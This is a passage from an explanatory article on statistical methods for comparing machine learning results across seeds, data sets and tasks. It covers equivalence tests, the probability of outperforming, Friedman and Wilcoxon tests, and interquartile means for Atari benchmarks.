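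The figures also depend on the normal distribution, which in effect rules out rare, severe failures. Suppose each run of B has a 1 in 20 chance of failing and scoring 30 points lower. That reduces B's expected score by 1.5 points, which is more than its lead, yet there is a 77 per cent chance that five runs would include no failures.

We can make a weaker statement without assuming normality. The range from the smallest to the largest of five differences misses the true median difference only if all five fall on the same side of it. This has a probability of 2/32, so the range is a 94 per cent confidence interval for the median. For the ten scores, it runs from 0.3 to 1.9, which happens to match the t-interval. But rare collapses barely affect the median.

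A frequentist can reply that the Bayesian analysis adds little here. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that, with a prior of this kind, their analysis gives the same numbers as the t-test. A one-sided test of the hypothesis that B's gain is at most 0.5 points gives p = 0.053, which is 1 − 0.947. Most of the improvement over the usual test therefore comes from replacing zero with a practical threshold, which requires no prior. The p-value still measures only how surprising the data would be if the gain were 0.5 points, whereas the posterior gives a probability for the gain itself. Most readers want that probability, but those who reject the prior have no reason to accept it.

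Williams suggests that a region of practical equivalence makes multiple comparisons less of a problem, but with a flat prior it offers limited protection. If B was the best of 20 variants, the posterior is still centred on B's average, which luck has inflated. A prior centred on zero would pull the estimate back towards a realistic value.

### How often one method beats the other

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to report the probability that one method scores higher than the other in a single comparison. They call an improvement meaningful if this probability is at least 0.75, a threshold that separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks.

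In the ten scores, B beats A in 5 of 5 comparisons if the runs are paired, but in 18 of 25 (72 per cent) if every run of B is compared with every run of A. The paired figure estimates how often B wins when both methods get the same split and seed. The unpaired figure estimates how often B wins when each method draws its own split and seed, so A can win by drawing an easier split. If the scores are normally distributed with the observed spreads, a 0.75 probability that B wins corresponds to an average lead of 0.43 points for paired runs and 1.5 points for unpaired runs. A paper that uses 0.75 as a threshold therefore has to state whether it applies to paired or unpaired runs.

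Five wins out of five are also weaker evidence than they look. A bootstrap would resample five wins every time and give an interval of zero width at 100 per cent, which is why Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it only for probabilities below 0.95. An exact binomial interval runs from 48 to 100 per cent, which just includes the 50 per cent expected if the two methods were equal.

Their full rule requires the lower end of the interval to be above 0.5 and the upper end to be above 0.75. The second condition is mild, because it requires only that the data have not ruled out a probability of 0.75. A method that won 20 of 29 pairs, or 69 per cent, would pass.

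To test the rule, they simulated comparisons using the means and variances from their five tasks, with 50 runs of each method for the last two criteria.

| Criterion | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average lead above a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The second row is only weak evidence against using averages. The fixed threshold was twice the standard deviation of a single run, to match typical published gains. A method that wins 75 per cent of unpaired comparisons leads by only about 0.95 standard deviations, so it would almost never pass, however many runs the researcher added. Bouthillier and colleagues blame the threshold and note that a t-test would adjust it to the variance.

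"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" calculates that 29 runs of each method are enough to miss only 5 per cent of improvements at the 0.75 threshold, where the better method wins three-quarters of comparisons between runs. The formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the runs as unpaired. A researcher who pairs the runs and counts only the wins would miss about one in six of these improvements with 29 pairs, and would need about 40 pairs to miss only 5 per cent.

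### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. Welch's test on the ten scores gave p = 0.31, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.5 points. This does not show that A and B are equally good, since B could be 3 points better.

Benavoli and colleagues measured how often "not significant" meant "practically equal". They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets and tested each of the 540 comparisons with a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets.

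| Bayesian verdict | 341 non-significant results | 199 significant results |
|---|---|---|
| Practically equivalent | 74 | 6 |
| Practically different | 0 | 142 |
| Undecided | 267 | 51 |

Only 22 per cent of the non-significant results were good evidence of equivalence. Even that figure overstates how well the usual practice works, because 40 of the 74 came from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. Without that pair, the share is 12 per cent.

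A researcher who wants to show that two methods are equally good, for example because one needs less compute, needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the methods differ by at least the practical threshold. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests. For a threshold of 0.5 points, one test has to reject a difference of −0.5 or less and the other a difference of 0.5 or more, each at the 5 per cent level. This amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

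Small experiments can rarely show equivalence. With five pairs and the spread in the ten scores, the 90 per cent interval extends 2.13 × 0.288 = 0.61 points each way, so it would reach past 0.5 even if the observed difference were zero. At that spread, an experiment needs at least seven pairs to have any chance of showing equivalence, and about 16 to have an 80 per cent chance when the methods are truly equal. With unpaired runs, that 80 per cent chance requires about 180 runs of each method.

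### Why significant gains from small experiments are too large

In a small experiment, a modest true gain can reach significance only if chance inflates the estimate. Suppose B's true gain is 0.5 points and the researcher compares five unpaired runs of each method, with a standard error of 1.02 points. B's lead must be at least 2.31 × 1.02 = 2.36 points to be significant, so any significant lead for B is at least 4.7 times the true gain.

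| Design | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant lead | Minimum exaggeration | Chance of significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unpaired runs of each method | 1.02 | 2.36 | 4.7 times | 7% |
| 5 pairs | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 27% |
| 15 pairs | 0.17 | 0.36 | none | 80% |

In the first design, about one in nine significant results would favour A, the worse method. This can happen without dishonesty or a search through many variants. If researchers publish only significant results, the published gains will be too large on average, even when every experiment was fair.

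The same applies to B's lead of 1.1 points. If the true gain is about half a point, the result from five pairs could have been significant only if it overestimated that gain.

### What more seeds cannot show

More runs on one data set make the estimate for that data set more precise, but they carry no information about how B's gain varies from task to task. Let τ² be the variance of the true gain between tasks and s² the variance of the differences within a task. With T tasks and n pairs on each, the variance of the average gain, as an estimate for tasks in general, is

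τ²/T + s²/(Tn).

The next table assumes that τ is 1 point and takes s² = 0.415 from the ten scores.

| Tasks | Pairs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.53 |

Spreading the same ten runs over five tasks halves the standard error for a claim about tasks in general, whereas 990 additional runs on one task barely change it. However, one pair of runs per task gives very little information about any particular task. The researcher with one data set also cannot estimate τ, and so would have to guess it to calculate the first two standard errors.

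A result can also depend on model size and training budget. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank in larger models, and layer stacking lost its lead when training lasted longer. Repeating the small or short runs with more seeds would only have strengthened the evidence for the original advantage. The claim should therefore include the model size and training budget tested.

### Rank tests across data sets

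For comparisons on many data sets, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods and the Friedman test for more. Both treat each data set as one observation. For the Friedman test, the researcher ranks the k methods on each of N data sets, calculates the average rank R of each method, and computes

12N/(k(k + 1)) × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4].

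If three methods have average ranks of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 over ten data sets, the Friedman statistic is 10 × (12.5 − 12) = 5.0, which corresponds to p = 0.08.

Bouthillier and colleagues object that many papers use only three to five data sets, which leaves these tests with very little power. With five data sets, the signed-rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, the same limit as with five pairs of runs. They point to an alternative by Dror and colleagues, which accepts a method only if it improves on every data set after a correction for multiple tests. This works well with a few data sets but becomes very strict with many.

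Ranks also discard the size of a difference. Benavoli and colleagues compared the two nearly identical decision trees on 54 data sets. The difference was significant on the signed-rank test, with p below 0.001, because one tree was slightly better fairly consistently. The Bayesian version of the test, which counted differences of up to one point either way as practically equivalent, gave a probability of almost 100 per cent that the trees were equivalent in this sense.

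After a significant Friedman test, researchers often compare pairs of methods by their average ranks. These ranks depend on which other methods are in the study. Suppose A and B each win on five of ten data sets. When A wins, B comes second, but when B wins, methods C and D also finish ahead of A. A's average rank is then 2.5 and B's is 1.5, although neither beats the other more often. Comparing A and B directly avoids this dependence on other methods. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) adds that researchers must correct for the number of pairs compared, whichever pairwise test they choose.

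### Pooled scores across tasks

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually combine scores from many tasks into one number. They rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then report the mean or median over games. Agarwal and colleagues examined this practice by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games.

Medians from a few runs were noisy and biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, more than a third of its average lead over a rival. A reasonably precise median required 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than most projects can run. Using the mean instead can let a few games dominate the result.

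Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 9.0, the mean is 1.5, the median is 0.35 and the interquartile mean is 0.45. The interquartile mean varies less than the median when runs are few, and one extreme game cannot distort it. But it doesn't reflect how badly an algorithm does in its worst quarter of runs, so a method could fail completely on several games without affecting the result. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest plotting the whole distribution of scores as well. On the full Atari benchmark, the ranking of the algorithms depended on the summary measure, so the researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results.

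They also averaged the probability that one method outperforms another over the 16 games of another benchmark, Procgen. For several published improvements, this average was only 50 to 70 per cent. One method had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating the earlier method it was supposed to improve on.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a pooled score with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. Pooling many games makes this more reliable than a bootstrap on one task. In their check, the intervals were accurate from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) treats methods as cleanly separated when their intervals do not overlap, which is unsafe if the intervals are too narrow. When the intervals do overlap, Agarwal and colleagues recommend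 an interval for the difference between the methods.

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but not games, so its intervals describe how the result would vary if someone repeated the training on the same 26 games. To make a claim about games in general, the researcher would have to resample the games too, which would usually widen the interval.
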